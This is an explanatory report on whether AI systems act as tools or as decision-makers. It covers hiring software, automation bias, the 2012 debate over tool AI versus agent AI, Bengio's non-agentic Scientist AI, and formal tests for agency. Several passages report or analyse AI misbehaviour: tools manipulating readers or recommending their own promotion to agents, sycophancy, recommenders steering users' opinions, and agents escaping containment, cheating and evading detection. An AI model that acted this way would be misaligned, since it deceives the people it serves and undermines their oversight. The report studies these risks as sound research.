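# When "a tool, not a decision-maker" stops describing what AI systems do

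## What it means to call AI a tool and not a decision-maker

To call an AI system a tool and not a decision-maker is to claim that it only serves a person's purposes and that the person makes the decisions. Software companies say this about their products, and employers and public offices say it about the systems they buy. For example, a recruiter may say that her software only ranks the applicants and that she decides whom to interview.

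Suppose 400 people apply for the job she has to fill. The software scores each application and ranks the applicants. She opens the top 40, reads them properly, invites eight people and clicks a button that sends the other 392 a rejection. Her sentence contains three claims: that she selects among the options, that she starts the action, since no rejection goes out until she clicks, and that she answers for the result if somebody complains.

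Companies that sell such software describe it the same way. Workday, a large vendor of personnel software, states in *Trust by Design* that its AI "does not make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. The everyday version is "AI is just a tool - it matters how you use it". In *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*, Elavsky (2025) attacks this phrase for placing all ethical responsibility for a technology on its user. Elavsky accepts that AI is a tool but objects to the word "just". A narrower question to ask first is whether the person using the tool is the one making the choice.

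### How the three claims come apart

All three claims are true for the 32 applicants whose applications the recruiter read and rejected. For the 360 whose applications she never opened, she did start the rejections, and someone at the firm will have to answer for them. But she didn't compare any of those 360 with other applicants herself, and relied on the score instead.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), talked to over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for its report *Recruitment rewired*. Most of them thought their software only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that it was making them in practice, according to the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*. In one case study, a manager sees each applicant's answers and a score shown as red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in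 practice reads the green applications and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as fully automated, even if the manager clicks to confirm them, while a successful candidate in the same round may get a real human judgement.

The employers volunteered for these talks, and the ICO stresses that it carried out no audit. It doesn't put a number on "most", so the finding shows that the pattern exists but gives little indication of how common it is. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking firm, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

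The recruiter's sentence can also be largely true. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Since 2023, its recruiters have started each job with a list of recommended candidates, but they can skip it and search a database of over 180,000 CVs themselves. Across 58,765 jobs, they viewed an average of about 106 CVs and contacted about 23 people per job. Those averages combine jobs where recruiters used the list with jobs where they ignored it. Still, recruiters who can search the whole database and who view about 106 CVs to contact 23 people are selecting candidates.

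Sometimes a person makes the choice and the software carries it out. Many employers start by asking applicants yes/no questions, such as whether they may legally work in the UK, and the system filters out anyone who gives the wrong answer. The ICO's *Key findings* does not count the outcome as a decision, because the system applies a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate. Someone at the employer had already made the choice when they wrote the rule.

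People also choose the weights behind a suitability score, but the ICO doesn't count this as human involvement because design happens long before any real candidate appears. That reason alone would also apply to the yes/no filter. A better reason to distinguish them is that whoever writes "must have the right to work" knows exactly whom the rule will exclude, while whoever sets a score's weights doesn't know which applicants will score too low until the system runs.

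Responsibility for the result is the easiest part of a decision to separate from the rest. A recruiter may make every selection and still not be the one who answers to the regulator, because the ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* makes the employer responsible, as the "controller" of the applicants' data. A person can also be held responsible for what software does. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, recounts an April 2024 crash in which a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode killed a motorcyclist while the driver, who was supposed to be supervising, looked at a phone. Police arrested the driver on charges of vehicular homicide, even though the software was driving.

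### A rule from 1979, perhaps

In the best-known sentence linking decisions to accountability, a computer "must never make a management decision" because it "can never be held accountable". People usually credit it to a 1979 IBM training manual.

Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, collected what seems to be known about the sentence's origin. A Twitter user posted a picture of the page in February 2017, apparently its first appearance online, and said that it came from internal IBM training in 1979. Another person said the page had turned up among somebody's father's work documents. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's corporate archive searched several times and found nothing, which proves little, since branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. IBM's website now prints the sentence above Bonderud's article with the credit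 "IBM Training Manual, 1979", but adds no evidence for it. The attribution may well be right, but it rests on a picture and the word of the person who posted it.

The sentence is a rule about what managers must not let a computer do, and it would be pointless if computers couldn't do it. "AI is a tool" is usually meant as a description of how things already are. The difference matters because breaking a rule doesn't make it a bad rule, but it can make a description false. If a hospital's policy is that doctors decide, and the doctors sign whatever the screen shows, the policy is still a good one, but the statement "our doctors decide" has become false.

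People often move between describing AI as a tool and saying that it should be one. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) endorses a World Health Organization principle that "the final decision should remain with humans", but warns that doctors' over-reliance on the software threatens it in practice. The essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is more open than most about doing both. It offers its thesis as a description, a prediction and a prescription, and calls AI a tool that "we can and should remain in control of", though the claim that we can needs different evidence from the claim that we should.

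The IBM argument's conclusion also does not follow from its premise. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, gives a usable definition: an agent is accountable to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, if the forum can demand information about its actions, discuss that information with it and impose sanctions on it. Kun thinks much of today's AI fails this test but looks for ways to change that, whereas the IBM sentence uses the word "never". Even if computers can never be accountable, that does not rule out letting them make decisions, because the people who put them to work can explain those decisions and face the sanctions. A similar practical defence of calling AI a tool is that it keeps a person answerable. That would be a reason to hold the recruiter or her employer to account for the 360 rejections, but it would not show that she chose them.

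### The basic terms

In this report, a decision means selecting one option over others in a way that affects someone or something. This definition is broader than most legal ones, and a system can meet it without deliberating or having an inner life. A de facto decision is one that a system makes in practice, although a person is formally the decision-maker.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about Australian government agencies, uses AI to summarise incoming complaints. Staff use the summaries to route complaints and identify urgent ones. Its *AI Transparency Statement* nonetheless says, "We do not use AI in making decisions." This is a fair description of decisions under the office's legislation, which are reserved for its officers. But the order in which staff handle complaints also affects the people who made them, and a summary that omits the detail that makes a complaint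 urgent could delay it without anyone choosing to do so.

"Agent" is a more confusing word than "decision" because it has one established meaning in law and another in computing. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a standard summary of US law on the subject, the principal must agree to be represented, and the agent must agree to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. In computing, the term has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares several companies' definitions. OpenAI's emphasizes independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model directs its own process and keeps control of how it does the task. Here, "AI agent" means an AI system that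 pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software, accounts or machines.

An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that software does not agree to anything and cannot be disciplined with fines or prison, as a human agent can.

Their example of an overnight letter still illustrates delegation well, which means handing over a goal and leaving open some of the choices needed to reach it. You tell your agent to get a document somewhere by 10 a.m. and to spend at most $100. The Postal Service charges $75 and UPS charges $95, and you don't say which to use. If the agent picks UPS because they think the mail has been unreliable lately, the law will probably treat that as within the authority you gave. If the agent spends $150, that may exceed the authority, in which case the agent owes you $50. An AI agent given the same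 errand would also have to choose a courier, but it has no money to repay the $50.

### Reviewing a machine's output

Most descriptions of AI as a tool depend on a person checking the system's output. The override rate, which is the share of outputs the reviewer changes or rejects, is a poor measure of that checking on its own. Suppose a system gets 50 of every 1,000 cases wrong, and two reviewers each override 50 outputs. One catches 45 errors and spoils five correct outputs, while the other catches three errors and spoils 47 correct outputs. Both have an override rate of 5%, but only the first makes the results more accurate. A rate near zero is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the system is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped checking.

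The reason to suspect the latter is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even against contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two errors it produces: people follow wrong advice despite having information against it, and they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) adopts one measure of the first error from earlier work, counting the cases where someone first judged correctly and then accepted a wrong output. This requires a record of the person's own judgement from before the machine's output appeared, which ordinary workplace logs may not contain.

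The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI system, and 12 wrong out of 40 is a lot, so these figures can't be applied directly to hospitals. Still, these were specialists doing a familiar task, and even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

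Other evidence is milder. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did something like their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports that biased recommendations altered people's hiring choices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the effect appears to vary in size with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. Automation bias is therefore a good reason to measure what reviewers do in a given workplace, but not to assume that they are all inattentive.

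### Six questions to put to a system

These questions are a better guide to who is deciding than the job title of the person nearby, and someone outside the system can in principle check the answers. They do not cover who should be liable.

1. Which options does the system keep from the person? In one of the ICO's examples a company gets around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Nobody can regret passing over a candidate she never saw, so this has to be checked against the full pool and not against the shortlist.

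2. Who picks among the rest? A person may choose freely from what remains, or the system may present one option with a button beside it.

3. Does the action wait for a person? Some systems show an approval prompt, a request that someone allow an action before the system carries it out. Others go ahead unless somebody stops them, or simply go ahead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers it impossible for people to approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of them, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It then matters a good deal which actions wait.

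4. How often, and how accurately, does the reviewer depart from the output? The answer may change over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI wears down the very skills that checking it requires, so a test of reviewers in their first month may flatter the arrangement.

5. Can the effect be undone in time? A firm can withdraw a rejection letter, but that is not much help once someone else has the job.

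6. Who chooses the means when the first way fails? Say the courier's office is shut when the agent arrives with the letter. It could report back, try another courier, or hire a driver for $400. The person who gave the errand chose the goal and may never have thought about the shut office at all.

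## The proposal to build advanced AI as a tool

An AI that could name the best courier but not hire one would leave the decision to hire the $400 driver to the person who gave it the errand. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that even a very advanced AI could work this way. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person. As Karnofsky read it, the institute assumed that such an AI would act on its own goals, and so wanted to work out how to give it good ones. He complained that it had hardly considered an AI with no goals, which he called tool AI.

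### Google Maps and the missing last step

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage, which describes how the program scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, change the settings or ignore the suggestion. The program plans routes far better than Karnofsky does, but it isn't trying to maximise anything by getting him to take a particular route, so it has no reason to trick him.

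He then showed the difference between a tool and an agent with two short programs. Both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The tool then displays that action, with its likely effects and some alternatives, while the agent carries it out. A programmer who can write the agent can therefore write the tool by replacing the "execute" instruction with a "display" instruction.

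Karnofsky thought a tool should be the default picture of AGI, partly because practically all the software he knew of ran as a tool or easily could. IBM's Watson, for example, answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well list its top candidate answers with a score for each. He also suspected, though without high confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking any of them. If so, a program could always stop after that step and show the scored list instead of acting on it.

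Some people told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that anyone that reckless would not stop to use the institute's theories either, so the remedy was security against such people. Others asked how a tool would get the data it needs. He replied that it would recommend what to collect, and that programmers could remove human review of particular steps once experience showed that those steps worked. But removing reviews this way, one at a time and each for a good reason, can turn a tool into an agent without anybody having set out to build one.

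Karnofsky's distinction depends entirely on whether a person has to take the final action. By that standard, the recruiter's ranking software is a tool, even for the 360 applicants she never looked at. Karnofsky was worried about machines that deceive or overpower their users, and leaving the final action to a person may well help with that, but it helps much less in working out who made the decision.

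### What the display leaves out

A month later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), denying that software usually works by making suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without anyone approving each action, and factory robots and high-frequency trading programs operate the same way. People notice the small part of software that has a screen and forget the rest. They stay involved only where the advice is worth the time and effort it takes. This is a good answer to the appeal to existing software, although most of these examples are narrow jobs where engineers could specify a good result in advance.

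His more interesting reply is about the display step, which Karnofsky had treated as little more than printing. The chess computer Deep Blue can recommend a pawn move, but the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planning AI might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could verify that the protein will fold as predicted. If the programmers therefore tell the AI to prefer plans that users understand, it will choose its words by their effect on the reader. Scoring explanations by how accurate the reader's beliefs end up would reward a gloomy prophecy that the reader fulfils by acting on it, while a useful falsehood could score well if the measure is how good the outcome is.

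Karnofsky responded in the comments by proposing a procedure in which the program computes a plan, prints it by a fixed method that serves no goal, and answers questions about its effects. People adjust the program until the plan looks safe and then carry it out by other means. Yudkowsky replied that a question about a plan's effects is really about the effects someone cares about. In his example, two plans would get his grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. A program that doesn't represent music as valuable may leave out that loss, and one that lists every effect will never finish.

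Karnofsky pointed out that ordinary developers routinely make unreadable calculations usable, as Google Maps does by showing its results on a map. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a given film. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good ways of finding out, but neither he nor Yudkowsky checked.

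Google Maps is an easy case, because drivers mostly care about a few things its designers know about. Complaint summaries like the Commonwealth Ombudsman's are harder, because almost any detail could turn out to matter. Yudkowsky concluded that tool AI was not obviously the best idea and that building it safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent, but he did not conclude that it was a bad idea.

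### A plan that promotes the planner

Even if a tool AI displays its plans accurately, the best plan may be to let it act on its own. *Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014) considers what happens when we give a tool AI a goal and ask for the best plan that our money, energy and influence allow. The AI is also one of our resources, and may be the most capable one. A good plan makes full use of its best resource, so for almost any goal the top suggestion will be some version of "turn me into an agent with that goal". The plan could also be less direct, such as copying the software into another system or having people constantly consult it and do what it recommends.

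For a tool to recommend turning it into an agent, its search must include the tool itself as an available resource. Google Maps doesn't meet this condition because it searches only over roads. The goal must also be one where acting without a person pays off, and the scoring must put little value on people staying in charge. If all these conditions hold, the plan ranks first, but somebody still has to carry it out. Armstrong goes further and calls the tool "motivated" to make us turn it into an agent, which assumes preferences that Karnofsky's tool by definition lacks.

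One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not turn itself into an agent. Armstrong answered that it could still suggest a plan that would turn it into one. He conceded that he could vouch for the argument only in a toy setup, and said that applying it to real systems would be a much longer project.

The argument is quite ordinary, though, as a prediction about advice. A consultant asked how three people can handle 10,000 applications will probably recommend that the software send the rejections. A planning AI could easily suggest the same, and the manager might agree without being deceived, because the plan is good by the criteria she set.

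### The price of waiting for a person

The case for removing human approval grows stronger as software gets faster. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process can save no more time than that step was taking. Suppose software needs ten minutes to prepare a case and a person needs another ten to approve it. Removing the person would double the speed. If the software improves and needs only one minute, the process takes 11 minutes, and removing her would make it 11 times as fast, even though she works as well as before.

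Gwern uses the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs, to illustrate how the human role declines. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by picking among the moves their programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people's contribution shrank to preparing openings.

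The calculation assumes that a person must review every case and that speed is worth paying for. A trading firm may lose out by waiting a fraction of a second, but for an employer that takes six weeks to fill a job, a ten-minute review hardly matters except for the reviewer's wages. Firms can also hire more reviewers or send them only the risky cases. Chess players could tell from wins and losses when the human was making the team worse, but most work has no such clear result, and the recruiter gets none for the applications she didn't read.

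Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents. One of the essay's examples is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose losses mounted faster than people could work out what was wrong. When a system acts that quickly, waiting for human approval holds it back more, but its errors also do more damage before anyone can correct them. Still, the pressure to adopt agents that Gwern describes seems real, and it doesn't depend on anyone being reckless.

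In the technical half of the essay, Gwern makes the bolder claim that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its data, computations and actions learns more from the same resources. Similarly, a statistical trial that analyses results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed trial needs. Karnofsky's tool has a fixed data set, so it lacks this advantage unless people collect the data it recommends, which brings back the delay.

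Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. An agent can always choose only to communicate, in which case it is a tool. The proof assumes, as Gwern says, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. It also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so it doesn't show which would turn out better on a given company's budget.

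"Action" also has a broad meaning in this argument, including a neural network's choice of which parts of an image to process most, its choice of training examples, and its experiments on the outside world. A system that picks its own training examples is no closer to being able to hire a courier. The technical argument is a decent reason to let systems choose how they learn and compute. Letting them act on other people's money or careers needs a separate reason, and Gwern has to return to the disadvantages of waiting to provide one.

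### Capability without the agent

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) argues that intelligence can grow without agency growing with it. He compares intelligence to strength. The strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300 kg yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak can't, but with a forklift he can lift more than she can, and nobody thinks a forklift has goals. The GPT models behind chatbots had spent the vast majority of their training computation on one task, predicting how a sequence continues. In his view, most of their ability is therefore that of a general problem-solver that any agent, human or artificial, can use.

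If that is right, a model can become very capable without the kind of agency that Gwern thought would help. But Barak was describing how companies trained models in 2023, and the claim gets weaker as they spend more of their computing on training models to act. Barak also grants that fine-tuning, or just a prompt, can produce an AI agent on top of the model. It makes little difference to the people affected by that agent which component supplied the intelligence.

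Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build such a non-agentic system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and the pursuit of goals. They argue that an AI needs all three to cause a loss of human control. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only report probabilities. One part would produce theories that explain the data, and another would weigh those theories to answer questions.

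Several features of the design should keep the system from developing goals. It learns from a fixed set of data, so its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. It has no memory from one question to the next. It treats a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, whether or not the sentence is true, so it explains a text in which someone pleads to stay alive rather than imitating it. And each question should have a single correct probability, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects.

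That last feature is hard to guarantee because predictions can change what they predict. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may panic and cause it to fail, even though it would have survived if the system had forecast survival. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer.

In a later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They group the possible predictors by how well each meets the training objective. The limit is C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. With invented figures, if R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability is at most one in 10,000.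 The limit is reassuring only if C and R are small enough, and the case for that rests on argument rather than measurement. The result also doesn't cover misuse or the safety of any agent that people build around the predictor.

A user could easily turn Scientist AI into an agent. The 2025 paper describes how the user could keep asking the system what an agent would do to reach a goal, have other software carry out the answers, and feed the results back in. This restores the "execute" instruction that Karnofsky took out. Scientist AI may be a good answer to the fear that a tool will develop goals by itself, but it can't stop customers from wanting an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and also call for regulation and treaties.

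They also want to use the system as a guardrail for agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch while the predictor forecasts the consequences. If the guardrail automatically blocks any action whose risk is above a threshold, and the patch's risk is above it, the guardrail decides against the patch even though it has no goals. The people who set the threshold are then in the same position as those who set the weights of a suitability score.

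### Checking the 2012 expectation

Critics of this debate object that nobody has said how to measure how "tool-like" a system is. Karnofsky's criterion is that a tool does not maximise any one quantity. This is hard to check from outside because, as he noted, any set of actions can be described as maximising some quantity. Commenters on Armstrong's post argued about robot vacuum cleaners, thermostats and driverless cars, and one asked for a technical definition before any more scenarios. Armstrong thought the concepts were clear at the extremes but muddled in the middle. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree but supply no scale. Mathematical definitions of agency are attempts to provide one. Without a scale, both sides can cite the same chatbot as evidence. It is much easier to check whether anything happens before a person acts.

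On that test, Karnofsky was right that the last step can be separated. By late 2026 people could ask a chatbot for a travel plan and book the trip themselves, or buy agents that write and run code, shop and send email. The same underlying model can do both kinds of work. An approval prompt in effect lets the user choose between "display" and "execute", and some products let the customer turn the prompt off.

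Karnofsky was wrong about the default, at least for the products that leading companies now promote. They also sell versions that only display their output, but they train their models to act. Demand for agents is visible even at LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build Scientist AI. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and they will first be used to monitor other companies' agents. Karnofsky did leave room for more automation once a tool had proved itself, so the existence of agents doesn't prove him wrong. But he expected trust to come first, and Gwern's argument about cost better explains why companies didn't wait. Sales figures can't confirm Gwern's technical argument in the same way, because customers may buy agents for convenience even if agents are no more intelligent than tools.

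The chatbots also fall short of what Karnofsky had in mind, which was a fixed display method that served no goal. Companies instead train models on people's ratings of their answers. Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that this rewards answers for their effect on the raters. One known result is sycophancy, where the model tells users what they want to hear. Yudkowsky had worried in 2012 about a display that selects its words by their effect on the reader, and sycophancy is a mild version of that in products that take no action.

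This commercial history suggests that people buy agents to save time, which doesn't show that agents are dangerous. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) gives more direct evidence of danger. It describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. These incidents support Karnofsky's view that agents carry risks that a display does not. They are not evidence for Armstrong's scenario, in which a tool persuades people to turn it into an agent, because these systems were already agents. They also don't show how often agents go wrong, which would require counting all the tasks they completed without trouble.

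## Formal tests for telling an agent from a device

When Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about tool AI in 2012, neither had a test for telling a tool from an agent. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company, and outside colleagues have since published two mathematical tests. Both are close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's older idea of the "intentional stance".

Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and want to predict its next move. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways. You could trace the electricity through the circuits (the physical stance) or follow the program's instructions (the design stance), but both are hopeless against a good chess program. The third way, the intentional stance, is to assume that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, then work out its best move. The prediction is the same whether or not the computer really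 has beliefs and desires. For Dennett the choice of stance is practical, and the same person may take the intentional stance to play the machine and the physical stance to repair it.

The obvious worry is that the intentional stance works for everything. In his lecture *True Believers* (1981), Dennett supposes that the lectern in the room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that. Attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern therefore adds no predictive power, whereas attributing them to a chess computer adds a lot. Dennett says that anyone is free to adopt the stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact.

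### Comparing two descriptions of the same behaviour

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn that comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal it optimises. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A falling stone is clearly a device, because Newton's laws predict its curved path, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is at the other extreme. One of its networks plays well just by reacting to the board, but describing that network as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

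The calculation starts by giving "agent" and "device" a probability of one half each. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

P(agent | x, y) = A(y | x) / (A(y | x) + D(y | x))

Here x is the series of inputs the system received and y is the series of outputs it produced. D(y | x) is the probability of those outputs if the system is a device. Nobody knows which device it would be, so D is a weighted average over a whole list:

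D(y | x) = Σ w(d) × d(y | x)

In this sum, d(y | x) is the probability that device d would produce the outputs, and w(d) is the starting weight of d. A(y | x) is the same kind of average over a list of goals. For each goal, the calculation finds the best action at every step and assumes that an agent usually takes it but sometimes errs. It also averages over all possible error rates, so nobody has to guess how often the agent errs.

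Orseau and colleagues tried this on a yellow triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small maze containing four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle can react only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, which allows more than 100 trillion different rules. Described as an agent, it has four possible goals, one for each balloon. They steered the triangle along various paths and compared the two descriptions.

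| What the triangle did | Better description |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device, by over 200 million to one |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device, by at least 30 million to one |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent, by about 940 to one |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent, by nearly 100,000 to one |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device, by about 12 to one |

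On the straight path to the magenta balloon, D was about 1 in 77 million and A about 1 in 82,000. Any particular path is improbable, so only the ratio matters, and here it gives a 99.9% probability of an agent. The clumsy path to the blue balloon is even stronger evidence of an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach. Neither description explains the random path well, but the formula has no third option, so it gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device.

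The maze is also a very easy setting, since the calculation uses a complete map and a short list of goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested only such small worlds, and tries a related method in more complex ones. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead scores how well one suspected goal predicts a system's behaviour. That seems more practical for a commercial product, where an investigator may suspect a particular goal but could hardly list every possible one.

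### Changing what an action leads to

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that the first test looks only at what a system actually does, so it may count a lucky fit as a goal. Their example is a rock that may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. They add that the test is little use for a system with only a couple of possible behaviours, because any description of such a system is already short.

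Kenton and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the world worked differently. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same. But a firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. They therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that determines which action the system takes in each situation.

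In the worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. A causal graph of this has three points joined by arrows, because the mouse's choice affects where it ends up, which affects whether it gets the cheese. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3.

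Kenton and colleagues then add a second point for each of the three, standing for the rule behind it: the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds on where the cheese is. The test is to change one rule and see whether the mouse's rule changes in response. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, choosing left succeeds with probability 0.7. If the mouse switches to the left, the graph gets an arrow from the cheese's rule to the mouse's rule.

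The experimenter has to keep the change in place for many rounds so that the mouse can learn about it. Moving the cheese once without the mouse seeing proves nothing, because the mouse can't know that it moved.

A second check tests whether the mouse adapts because of its choice's effects. The experimenter removes those effects, for example by putting the mouse on a random square regardless of its choice. Moving the cheese should then not change the mouse's rule. If the rule passes both checks, the mouse's choice counts as a decision in the graph. A similar check identifies the goal. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse should stop adapting to the ice, which shows that position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

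Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can alter every rule in the graph. Among other errors, the procedure assigns all the decisions of a human and a robot to a single agent when the two share a goal, which is a problem for anyone using it to find out who decides. It might well treat a recruiter and her software as a single agent too.

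### A route planner and a recommender

A route planner has a stored table of travel times that lists 20 minutes for the bridge and 30 for the tunnel, so it displays the bridge. Roadworks then raise the real time over the bridge to 45 minutes, and drivers who follow the display arrive later than they would through the tunnel. The planner is not an agent, because it keeps displaying the bridge, which its table still lists at 20 minutes.

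Live traffic data makes the planner harder to classify, because it now switches to the tunnel when there are roadworks, which looks like adapting. The second check is whether it would still switch if drivers ignored the display, so that its recommendations had no effect on anybody's journey. A system that picked routes to make journeys quick would then have no reason to respond to the roadworks. The planner would still switch, because it only ranks roads by the times it receives, so this version also fails the test for being an agent.

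Suppose a website retrains its post recommender every night by rewarding the picks that got clicks, and users tire of angry posts and begin to click on calm ones. The recommender's rule is fixed during the day, so it keeps picking angry posts, but after some retraining it picks calm ones. If the site instead showed random posts regardless of the recommender's picks, clicks would no longer depend on those picks and retraining would have nothing to respond to. The recommender together with its retraining is therefore an agent with clicks as its goal, but the model that runs on any one day is not an agent.

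Whoever applies the test chooses whether to count the training process as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues think it often should count when the aim is to detect goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This seems right for the recommender, because the retraining is part of the product and nobody chooses the new picks. But by the same reasoning, a thermostat plus its designers is an agent, since they would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms. If designers always count, the route planner is an agent too, as is almost everything else that people design with care. To work out who decides, it makes more sense to include automatic retraining and leave out the changes that people make.

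The details of training also matter. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, and other colleagues had earlier proposed rewarding recommenders for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for real clicks. The recommender would then gain nothing by pushing people towards extreme views that make their clicks easier to predict. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build such user models from past clicks. If people begin to react differently to what they see, the predictions change, and so do the recommendations. The recommender may therefore still be steering opinions to get clicks, even though the proposal's diagram shows no such incentive.

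Kenton and colleagues think that most systems that learn by trial and error need retraining before they adapt. An AI agent built on a language model may adapt without retraining. If someone tells it that the courier's office is shut, it may find another courier in the same session.

### One system, many readings

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that for any system whose behaviour involves no chance, there is some combination of a goal and beliefs about the world for which that behaviour, and no other, is best. In their construction, which is close to Dennett's lectern, the system "believes" that it has no hope of success unless it acts exactly as it does. Many other combinations usually fit too, and they can be very different from one another. So if an agent is anything that acts in the best way for some goal, we can't tell agents from devices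 even if we know how a system would respond to every possible input. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether the method of Orseau and colleagues can work in principle.

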